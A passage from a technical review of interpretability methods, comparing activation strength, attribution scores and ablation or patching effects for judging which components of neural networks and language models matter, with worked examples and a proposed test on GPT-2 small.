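2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation taken from the contrasting prompt. Hold all other attention heads at their original values, and record what the receiver would compute.
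3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logits.

The second step blocks routes through other heads, but the model still recalculates its MLPs and normalisation. The "direct" route from one head to another therefore includes any influence that passes through the MLPs between them.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to any set of routes. Experimenters rewrite the network so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. They can then give the contrasting input to some routes and the original input to the rest.

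Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test an explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. In the simplest explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer looks for a token marked "A". The researchers kept only the routes this explanation needs and gave all the others a random input. A score of 0% means the explanation is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it matches the model's loss on every example. The simple explanation scored 28.2%. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to the token itself raised the score to 48.6%, so the simple explanation had left out routes that much of the behaviour used.

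The two studies also differed in how many routes they patched at once. *Interpretability in the Wild* changed one route and left the others intact, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues changed every route outside their explanation. Changing a route can have a different effect when other routes are changed too.

### When a route's effect depends on other routes

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, show this with a network that computes

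d = a + b − a × b

When the inputs are 0 or 1, the output is 1 if either input is 1. Each input reaches the output directly and also through a component c that computes the product. Giving each route its own copy of its input turns the formula into

d = a₁ + b₁ − a₂ × b₂

Let a and b both equal 1, so d = 1, and let patching set a copy to 0. Patching only a₂ raises the output from 1 to 2, so the route from a through c contributes −1. If the experimenter has already patched all the other routes, b₂ is 0, so the product is 0 whatever a₂ is and the route contributes nothing. The table compares patching one route in the intact network ("remove one") with keeping one route and patching all the others ("keep one").

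| Route | Remove one | Keep one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a through c | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b through c | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the real output. The remove-one measurements count the product twice, and the keep-one measurements never count it.

Averaging over every background takes too long in a large network, so Liu and colleagues apply integrated gradients to routes instead, multiplying the gradients along each route at every step. For the route from a through c, the gradient is −b₂. As both inputs grow from 0 to 1, b₂ averages 0.5, so the route's contribution is −0.5, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods agree for any network whose output is linear in each route's copy of the input when the others stay fixed, but they may differ for other networks.

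*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in ordinary activation patching. The effect measured by patching combines a component's own effect with an interaction term, which reflects how that effect depends on other components. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the interaction term hid some components and made others seem more important than they were.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. One neuron in the first layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". It affected the score through 16,384 routes, whose positive and negative contributions almost cancelled. A strongly active neuron can therefore have large positive and negative effects on the output but a small net effect.

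They then patched this neuron's 100 strongest routes while setting random selections of other first-layer neurons to their baseline values, using 3,001 backgrounds in all. Integrated gradients came close to the remove-one effects, and the difference was often much smaller than the variation between backgrounds. For these routes, the choice of which other neurons to leave intact could matter more than the choice between gradients and patching. The classifier is small, though, and integrated gradients also depend on a baseline, here a black image. The steps between the black image and the input are dimmed digits that the network may never have seen in training.

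### Causes that single interventions miss

Philosophers have long studied these problems. On the counterfactual theory of causation, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. But if two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock alone would have broken it, the bottle would still have broken if only one had been thrown, so neither rock seems to be a cause. Mueller argues that most interpretability methods rely on this theory and therefore miss duplicated components, as in the max(p, q) example.

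It helps to insert activations as well as remove them, because each intervention can miss components that the other detects. Suppose two components produce signals p and q, and the output is max(p, q). If both signals are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but if both are 0, inserting a value of 1 for either raises the output to 1. If the output is instead min(p, q), inserting a 1 for either signal when both are 0 has no effect, while removing either one when both are 1 reduces the output to 0. Using both interventions detects the components in both cases, but larger groups of duplicated components may still require a search over combinations.

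The second problem Mueller describes is that a cause doesn't always affect everything further down the causal chain. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker. Similarly, component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has no net effect on the output. A search that keeps only components with a net effect on the output would then leave out A, which is part of how B works.

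Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but the circuit included nothing that fed into it. When Mueller repeated the search and measured effects on that feature's activation, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. They had been missing from the circuit because the earlier search measured their effect on the final answer.

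It is unclear how often researchers miss important components in this way. Mueller notes that components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still has a measurable effect. In 2024, he knew of no demonstration that components in a large language model can be fully redundant while all of them are active. Published circuits can still omit components with small effects, because researchers usually discard any component whose effect is below a threshold.

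### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same test. Suppose four components contribute 3, 7, 4 and 6 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 9. The first two components are a sufficient circuit, and so are the last two. Neither pair is necessary, because the model still gives the right answer when either pair is removed from the intact network.

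In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could run every possible subnetwork alone. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a combination of logic gates in more than 500 ways. With only six hidden neurons, many of these circuits must overlap, so they aren't 85 separate mechanisms. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

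A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a small network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that large models will also have several circuits for one task. The number of possible sets of connections grows so quickly with model size that some very different sets must produce nearly the same total. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between these totals won't change the prediction.

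This proves that such circuits exist but does not show that they are common in the groups of neurons researchers report. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of such groups in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from studying prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that several parallel pathways in Llama-2-7B generate the answer during step-by-step reasoning.

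### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can be necessary for a task simply because the model needs it for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks and five language models. For each example, it kept the 10% of components with the highest gradient-based scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples.

The study tested whether examples of a task shared components (consistency). It also tested whether zeroing a task's circuit hurt performance on that task more than zeroing a random set of components of the same size and type (necessity), and more than zeroing other tasks' circuits (specificity). It ran the tests on whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and again on single MLP neurons. The table shows results for two ways of calculating the scores, integrated gradients and RelP.

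| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (integrated gradients) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, with RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra damage from a task's own circuit (integrated gradients) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, with RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, and most were necessary, but they were hardly specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task about as much as zeroing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but those for different examples of the same task shared few neurons.

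How necessary the circuits were also varied. Zeroing the circuits for a Boolean logic task did little more damage than zeroing random sets, and zeroing the neuron circuits for indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task. The main conclusions held when the study used averages instead of zeros.

The scoring method strongly affected which components were included in a circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A drop in performance after ablating a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is specific to one task, unless the researcher also ablates circuits for other tasks.

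### How far a precise question helps

Researchers who defend interventions reply that many of these conflicts disappear once someone states exactly what they want to know. Zero ablation suits an engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation. Average or optimal ablation suits a researcher who wants to know whether the head's information about the input matters. Patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre is the natural way to test how a model distinguishes the two. *Thinking Sparks!* applies this reasoning to its own results, treating a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model cannot perform as well with those heads switched off completely. Mueller likewise thinks that counterfactual methods are good enough if researchers interpret them correctly.

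This reply explains the disagreement over b, where zero and average ablation give correct answers to different questions, and the conflict between patching and ablation in the yes-or-no network. Li and Janson also argue that their question has a single best answer among methods that remove all information about the input. This is true by definition if importance means the smallest unavoidable loss, but an engineer who plans to delete the component without adding a constant in its place has no reason to accept that definition.

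A component's contribution depends on which other components are working, so researchers must specify this background when they measure it. For example, the route from a through c contributes −1 in the intact network, 0 when every other route is patched, and −0.5 averaged over all backgrounds.

Fixing the behaviour and the test in advance doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues did both and still found 85 circuits that passed. They suggest this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control the network's behaviour. It matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling one circuit that is sufficient for it may leave another intact.

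## Whether the answer changes with the unit of analysis

Every measurement of activation strength or causal importance depends on how researchers divide a network into components. Suppose a network spreads one signal evenly over 100 neurons. Each neuron might be strongly active, yet removing any one of them would remove only 1% of the signal. Strength would seem to be a poor guide to importance, but only because the researchers measured single neurons instead of the whole group. If this is the usual reason for the mismatch, strength should be a good guide to importance when researchers choose better components.

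### Equal roles, unequal variance

One way to test this is to build a network whose parts are known in advance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. One output had to copy a particular input. The other had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even:

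easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining 27 inputs were noise. After training, the network got both outputs right on new examples. Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the last hidden layer, where the two features have the same role because the network only has to read off a yes or no for each.

A feature's strength here is the share of the layer's variance that its value can predict. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that discusses the implications for neuroscience, reports that this share was over 50% for the easy feature and only about 5% for the hard one. A plot of the layer's two main directions of variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. Even the neurons that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

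The output weights can compensate for a difference like this. Suppose the easy feature moves the activity by 3 in either direction and the hard feature moves it by 1, so their variances are 9 and 1. If the weights that read the hard feature are three times as large, both features move their outputs by the same amount. This is the same problem as arbitrary scale, except that training sets the scale here.

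The easy feature accounts for more variance partly because the network learns it first. Even before training, a simple classifier can read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The variance this feature accounts for keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while the network is improving on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance between the two features narrowed but didn't close.

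The rest of the gap has to do with the number of ways a network can compute a hard feature. To work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true, a network can check for "X or Y" and rule out "X and Y", or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". Neurons that carry these intermediate results vary with particular combinations of inputs, and a regression on the final answer misses much of that variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all the combinations of the relevant inputs explained together. This alone left a large gap, which disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first.

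Defining the part more widely recovers some of the missing strength. But the order in which the network learned the features also changed how strongly it represented each one, even though its behaviour was the same either way. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. The bias shrank or reversed in a few combinations of architecture, training method and task, so no fixed correction would work everywhere. These were controlled tasks designed to give the features equal roles. The results show that variance can mislead even when the parts are correctly identified, but not how often this happens in a large language model.

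### Removing a neuron or a direction

Researchers don't know beforehand which parts of an ordinary language model are the right ones to analyze, and the measured importance can change greatly depending on whether they choose single neurons or directions. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units in each MLP compute logical combinations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates very common tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. A rise in loss of that size would lower the correct token's probability by about 0.1%.

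Oskin then removed the direction for this distinction from the output of the whole layer, which deletes the signal no matter how many units contribute to it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a unit that detects sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that researchers who ablate units in a redundant network systematically understate the importance of what those units represent.

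That seems right as a warning, but the ratios are hard to interpret. Oskin reports them without the absolute losses. If removing a random direction raises the loss by 0.00001 nats, removing the chosen direction raises it by only about 0.0015. The random directions also had the same length as the chosen one, but a random direction among the layer's 768 dimensions may carry much less of the layer's signal. If so, activation strength might have predicted the result. The results also come from a single training run of an unusual architecture.

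The comparison is clearer between larger parts of the same model. The logical units supplied 42% of the MLP's output in the first layer and 47% in two of the later layers. Removing them from the first layer raised perplexity by 187, while removing them from any one deeper layer raised it by only 1 to 6. Their share of the output was therefore almost useless for predicting which layer's units mattered most. The deeper layers do matter together, since removing the logical units from every layer raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5. Removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary neurons raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the damage had little to do with the units being logical.

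### Axes that predict a variable but can be removed

Directions can also be the wrong unit of analysis, particularly if researchers choose them by how well they predict a variable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten recurrent networks on a task from neuroscience. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal that determines which one it must judge. For each of these three variables, they used regression to find the single axis in the network's activity that best predicted it. The axes explained 77% of the variance in motion, 76% in colour and more than 99.9% in context.

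Removing any one of these axes at every time step changed the network's normal accuracy of about 87% by less than 0.5%. The result for the context axis is the most surprising, because the network can't do the task without information about which kind of evidence is relevant. That information must have survived elsewhere in its activity.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one neuron carries s + d and another carries d, where s is the signal and d is unrelated activity. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s perfectly, so a regression will find that axis. Removing the axis leaves both neurons with s/2 + d. If a third neuron also carries d, the network can still subtract it and recover the signal. Timing may also have contributed, because Saha and colleagues fitted the axes to activity at the end of the stimulus but removed them throughout the trial.

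Motion and colour were easier to separate using larger groups of directions. A linear transformation was trained to divide the network's activity into a motion part, a colour part and a remainder, so that the motion part contained enough information to judge motion and the colour part enough to judge colour. Removing a motion part with 15 dimensions lowered accuracy on motion by about 39%, roughly to chance, and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. Removing the colour part mainly lowered accuracy on colour. Random transformations with the same amount of stretching produced almost no separation, so the method's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

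In another experiment, Saha and colleagues tested whether variance could identify the right neurons. They trained networks on 11 tasks and compared how much each neuron varied during two unrelated ones:

score = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

They then removed the neurons with the most extreme scores in each direction. The table shows the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative values set to zero. A perfect separation would score close to 1. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

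| Parts removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of directions, rotation only | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of directions, any invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Variance was a good guide for choosing neurons in the softplus networks but not in the tanh networks, although both kinds got more than 95% of trials right on every task. A search for better groups of neurons in the tanh networks scored only 0.08, so the main problem there was using neurons as the unit of analysis rather than using variance to choose them. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, even the best linear map scored no more than 0.052, so these tasks may not have separate parts to find.

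Saha and colleagues needed information about effects to find these better parts. Their search used the correct outputs for each task, and they kept the version whose removal did the most selective damage in a preliminary test. They didn't test whether variance within the new parts predicts how much damage removing them does.

### How one feature's effect changes with context

Sparse autoencoders identify features from activations alone, so they offer a better test of whether activation strength could replace intervention. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can distort which of these features look important, but a feature's effect can also vary for ordinary reasons.

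In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied features from three types of autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B. Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of one fixed direction from the residual stream, so the immediate change always points the same way. They removed each feature on up to 64 prompts and checked whether the resulting changes in the logits also pointed the same way.

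Of 10,632 features selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The method found no pattern in most of the others.

Hoang and colleagues also looked at features that are active when a model copies words or applies a rule given in the prompt. These features are unlikely to have a consistent direction, because a feature that helps with copying has to raise the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Measuring its effect only on the score of "apple" would show that it mattered on some prompts and not others, even if it were equally active on all of them.

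The same study includes one of the few direct controls for activation strength. For each of four tasks, Hoang and colleagues selected the features that were active on at least 90% of examples and stayed active across different prompt templates. They removed these features together, then repeated the test with 20 sets of other features that fired about as often and as strongly. The table shows the results for one type of autoencoder, TopK, on only the examples that the intact model answered correctly.

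| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without selected features | Accuracy without matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The selected features did more damage in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, though the difference was 2.6 percentage points on the copying task with a ReLU autoencoder (95.7% against 98.3%).

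Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Hoang and colleagues found important features by recording which ones were reliably active during a task, without any interventions. But control features with similar activation frequency and strength mattered far less, so those two measures can't account for most of the damage. The match was probably imperfect, because the researchers had already selected every feature that met their thresholds, and each control feature must have missed at least one threshold. Consistent activity across templates may therefore explain some of the difference.

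### Firing frequency and estimated importance

Firing frequency may even be negatively related to causal importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared how often features fire with whether they passed a threshold of estimated importance, in 20 autoencoders of four types. In three of the types, the rank correlation was between −0.70 and −0.10, so features that fired rarely were more likely to count as important. In TopK autoencoders, it was +0.74. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, which links how often a feature fires to how large its activations are. Larger activations then raise the importance scores directly, because the scores are attribution-patching estimates, which multiply activation by gradient.

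Sarkar and Deka checked these estimates against exact patching for 1,000 features and found a rank correlation of 0.838. The estimates correlated more weakly with the effects of zero ablation (0.36) and average ablation (0.19, not distinguishable from zero). The negative link with frequency therefore applies to estimated patching effects and might not hold if the features were ablated.

Several of the preprint's other results follow from its threshold. Sarkar and Deka counted a feature as important if its score was in the top 2%. In an autoencoder with 16,384 features, that is always 328 features, so finding 328 in both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, and in each of eight layers, doesn't show how many features matter. They acknowledge this and base their comparison of the two models on the similar shapes of their score distributions. The finding that about 98% of active features are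 "inert" in Gemma and Llama also comes mostly from the 2% rule.

Another of Sarkar and Deka's results doesn't follow automatically. They kept the numerical cut-off from the smallest autoencoder and applied it to autoencoders with up to 64 times as many features. The number of features that ever fired grew 15.6-fold, while the number above the cut-off grew only 4.35-fold, which suggests that most of the additional features have little effect. But with a cut-off ten times lower, the number above it grew 21-fold, faster than the number that fired, and the result failed the robustness test they had set in advance. An appendix reports 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for cut-offs from 0.25 to 4 times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth the main text gives for a cut-off 0.3 times the original.

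Causal dimensionality is the effective number of directions in a layer to which the output is sensitive. Sarkar and Deka estimate it at about 1,990 for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an interval from 545 to 5,130. The layer has only 2,304 dimensions, so the part of the interval above that number is impossible. Shafran and Geva defined sensitivity differently and found only a few dozen such directions in larger models.

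The number of features that pass the cut-off also depends on the autoencoder. When Sarkar and Deka replaced its trained encoder with a random one and kept the directions in which features write, the number rose from 328 to 3,040. Estimated importance also depends on the text. For a small Pythia model, an earlier study had identified 56 features involved in subject-verb agreement. On suitable sentences, 55 of them were in the top 5% by estimated importance, but on general text the method recovered only about 4% of them. A feature can therefore be central to one behaviour and look unimportant on average.

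### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers may not need learned features to find small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". They kept about 200 MLP neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. This preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing those 200 instead removed almost all of it. A circuit of autoencoder features that performed similarly was about the same size.

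This depended on using the neurons' activations rather than the MLP's output vector, which mixes them. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the output vector. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful signals with single neurons. That alone can't be enough, since tanh also acts on each neuron separately, and Saha and colleagues found no such alignment in their tanh networks.

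A single neuron can have a large effect, even though removing one unit did almost nothing in Oskin's example. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They scaled one neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal activation. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

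These results don't show that the most active neurons are the important ones, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP, which takes downstream sensitivity into account, and didn't test a ranking by activation alone. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but switching to RelP removed the difference. Neurons may therefore have looked worse than features partly because of how researchers scored them. Arora and colleagues also point out that an earlier study of circuits tested neurons selected by an activation threshold, but not neurons selected by its own gradient-based method.

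The sentences also followed a few fixed templates, so a circuit for more varied text might need many more neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that neuron circuits for different examples of the same task had very little in common.

### What better parts could and couldn't fix

When a network splits one signal among many neurons, treating the whole signal as one direction gives a fairer measure of its importance. Grouping can also help when one signal backs up another. In the max(p, q) example, removing the two signals together as one part eliminates the output. But it is hard to know which signals to group, because two signals can be equally active without being substitutes for each other. Researchers usually need an intervention, or some knowledge of the later weights, to tell whether they are.

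The problem of scale remains even with the right parts, as the easy and hard features show. In a purely additive network, changing the units removes it. If y = 10a + 0.1b, we can define A = 10a and B = 0.1b, so that y = A + B and the strength of each part equals its effect when set to zero. But strength predicts importance here only because the new definitions include the outgoing weights, which the original activations lack.

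In a nonlinear network, no fixed choice of units makes activation strength match causal importance. In the tanh(a + b) example, removing a has almost no effect when b is large, so any scale that is right for a at one value of b is wrong at another. Hoang and colleagues' features have the same problem because their effects vary from prompt to prompt.

Dividing a network into better parts can still make activation strength a more useful guide to importance. For example, the size-only pruning rule worked better after Chen and colleagues changed the coordinates of Llama-2-7B. But the rule only picks activations that can be safely discarded in bulk, so we can learn little from its improvement about how to rank the parts of a circuit. Even Bushnaq and colleagues, who used ablations to train the parts themselves, needed a separate network to predict when each part matters.

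## How to test activation strength against measured effect

Most of the studies described so far compare only two or three ways of judging importance. To tell the four positions apart, an experiment would need to rank the same components by activation strength, attribution score and measured effect, then measure the effects again with the top-ranked components removed. GPT-2 small is convenient for this because it has only 144 attention heads and its indirect-object circuit gives known results to check against.

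Researchers should write down what each position predicts before they see the results. The thresholds in the table are only examples. Two random sets of 20 heads would share about three.

| Position | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Strong activation is a good enough guide | The 20 strongest heads include at least 10 of the 20 with the largest single effects |
| Activity does not reveal contribution | The 20 strongest heads include no more than 5 of them |
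| Activation is informative when combined with downstream sensitivity | The 20 heads with the highest attribution scores include at least 15 of them |
| Importance depends on which other parts are working | Removing the leading heads moves at least 3 heads from the bottom half of the ranking into the top 20, and removing matched random heads moves fewer |

More than one of these predictions can be correct. Attribution scores may predict measured effect whether or not activation strength does, and heads that matter only after the network is damaged could appear with any of the other results.

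### Choosing the behaviour and the output measure

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows why researchers have to fix the output measure first. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the circuit in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers.

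Fixing the output measure cut the disagreement to 59%, while fixing any other single setting left it at 70% or more. Some of the disagreement came from circuit size alone, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size.

The measure must also be able to detect an ablation's effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on addition problems, where it scored 0%, and on copying short word sequences, where it scored 99.5%. An ablation can't lower a score of 0%, and when the score is near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Measuring the log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems. Researchers could also record the right answer's rank among all possible tokens. This rank stays the same if an ablation only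 shrinks every logit by the same factor, so it helps distinguish a loss of confidence from a change in which tokens the model favours.

Researchers should first check that the ablation removes the intended component. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs and then mixes them with a matrix. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output. The effects measured with this code had almost no correlation with those from a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

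### Taking the measurements

The experiment itself has six steps:

1. Split the prompts at random into two halves and set one half aside.
2. Record each head's strength, both as the average size of its output and as its variance.
3. Calculate each head's attribution score, once for replacing its output with zero and once for replacing it with its average.
4. Ablate each head by itself, again once with zero and once with the average, and measure the change in the output.
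5. Remove the three heads with the largest effects together, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other 141.
6. Repeat the measurements on the half set aside, and on prompts with a different sentence structure.

Activation size is the natural measure to compare with the effect of zero ablation, and variance with the effect of mean ablation, so a fair test should include both pairings. It should also compare the rankings by strength and by effect within each layer, since activations tend to grow with depth.

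The check on new prompts can give consistent results and still be weak evidence. Huang's ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical on two halves of 100 examples each (rank correlation 0.974), but both halves followed the same template. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes variation caused by drawing different data from variation caused by the choice of method. Splitting the prompts tests only for the first kind.

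Another useful check is to measure the heads' effect on a different task. Huang's five leading heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on the held-out copying examples, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on addition by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets of five heads showed a gap at least that large. In a rerun with more examples, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched it. These heads matter for copying, but they may matter about as much for other tasks.

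### Controls for damage that any change would cause

The simplest control is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers as the heads being tested. In one of the models in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), this eliminated 97.1% of the benefit the model normally gets from seeing a passage twice. Almost any set of heads would have looked essential in that model, so the paper treats it as a caveat rather than as evidence.

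*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tests groups of heads that focus their attention on the same inputs by comparing the effect of removing each group with the effect of removing random heads. In two ordinary language models, removing such a group did more damage. In a mixture-of-experts model, the group was statistically real, but removing it improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that shared activity can be used to propose a circuit but not to confirm one. Xu drew only five random sets per test, which is too few. One result was 36 standard deviations above the controls, largely because those five sets gave very similar results.

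Comparing a component with random heads doesn't control for the size of the change, which is usually larger for a strong component, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to any large change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this in an image classifier by replacing each block's output with its average. As a control, the study used the same change with its entries shuffled, which kept its size exactly the same but meant it no longer matched what the block had computed.

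Removing the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while the shuffled change at the same place lowered it by 1.29. The effect of removing this block alone is therefore almost no evidence of what it computes, although an ordinary analysis would have ranked it the most important block in the model. The test can detect when a component's content matters, because in another classifier, DeiT-Small, removing a layer's output lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did.

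In Kousar and Zia's main model, the shuffled control showed that activation strength was predicting how much each ablation changed the network. Across the six attention blocks, damage rose almost in proportion to the size of the change (r = 0.97), so a ranking by strength would have matched the damage closely, but shuffled changes followed the same pattern (r = 1.00). What the blocks computed mattered much more when all six were removed together: accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the blocks' alignment with each other.

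Normalisation can offset part of an ablation by rescaling the remaining signals, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out. To control for this, researchers can repeat each ablation with the normalisation divisors frozen at their values in the intact model, then compare the two results to see how much of the effect comes from rescaling. When Gong and colleagues froze the divisors in their conditional co-ablation experiment, the documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth and became easier to distinguish from other heads (AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983). Normalisation therefore can't explain why those heads stood out. Researchers could instead use the GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation, but retraining may have changed their circuits.

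### Repeating the experiment on other networks

Training the same kind of network from several random starting points can matter more than drawing new prompts. In an experiment close to the one proposed here, Ye (2026, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*) trained four-layer networks to reverse or sort lists of numbers, with up to ten random starts per task, and ranked 20 components by gradient and by measured effect. With average ablation, the rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and zero ablation gave similar figures. Correlations for individual sorting networks ranged from 0.64 to −0.18, so someone who had trained only one could have concluded either that gradients work fairly well or that they mislead.

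Ye used gradients to measure how sensitive the loss was to each component's weights, leaving out the change in activation. This score is common in pruning but differs from attribution patching, so the poor result for sorting is only indirect evidence against combining activation with sensitivity. Ye also didn't rank components by activation strength.

Some attention heads in the sorting networks had large gradients but small effects when removed individually. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. With an average of 3.5 such heads per network, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss was roughly four times their sum. Ye calls the joint loss 14 times what the individual results predict, but that compares it with the average loss for a single head. Removing heads only one at a time would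 have missed this large interaction.

Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a circuit is correct. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits found with 40 different random seeds overlapped by 0.973 on average, where 1 means identical. The method keeps only components that turn up often enough across many random deletions, so its results are stable by design and could contain the same mistake in every run.

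### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Five components have the strengths and effects shown below. Removing B changes the effect of D but not the effects of the other components.

| Component | Strength | Attribution score | Effect when removed alone | Effect once B is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | – |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
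| D | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| E | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

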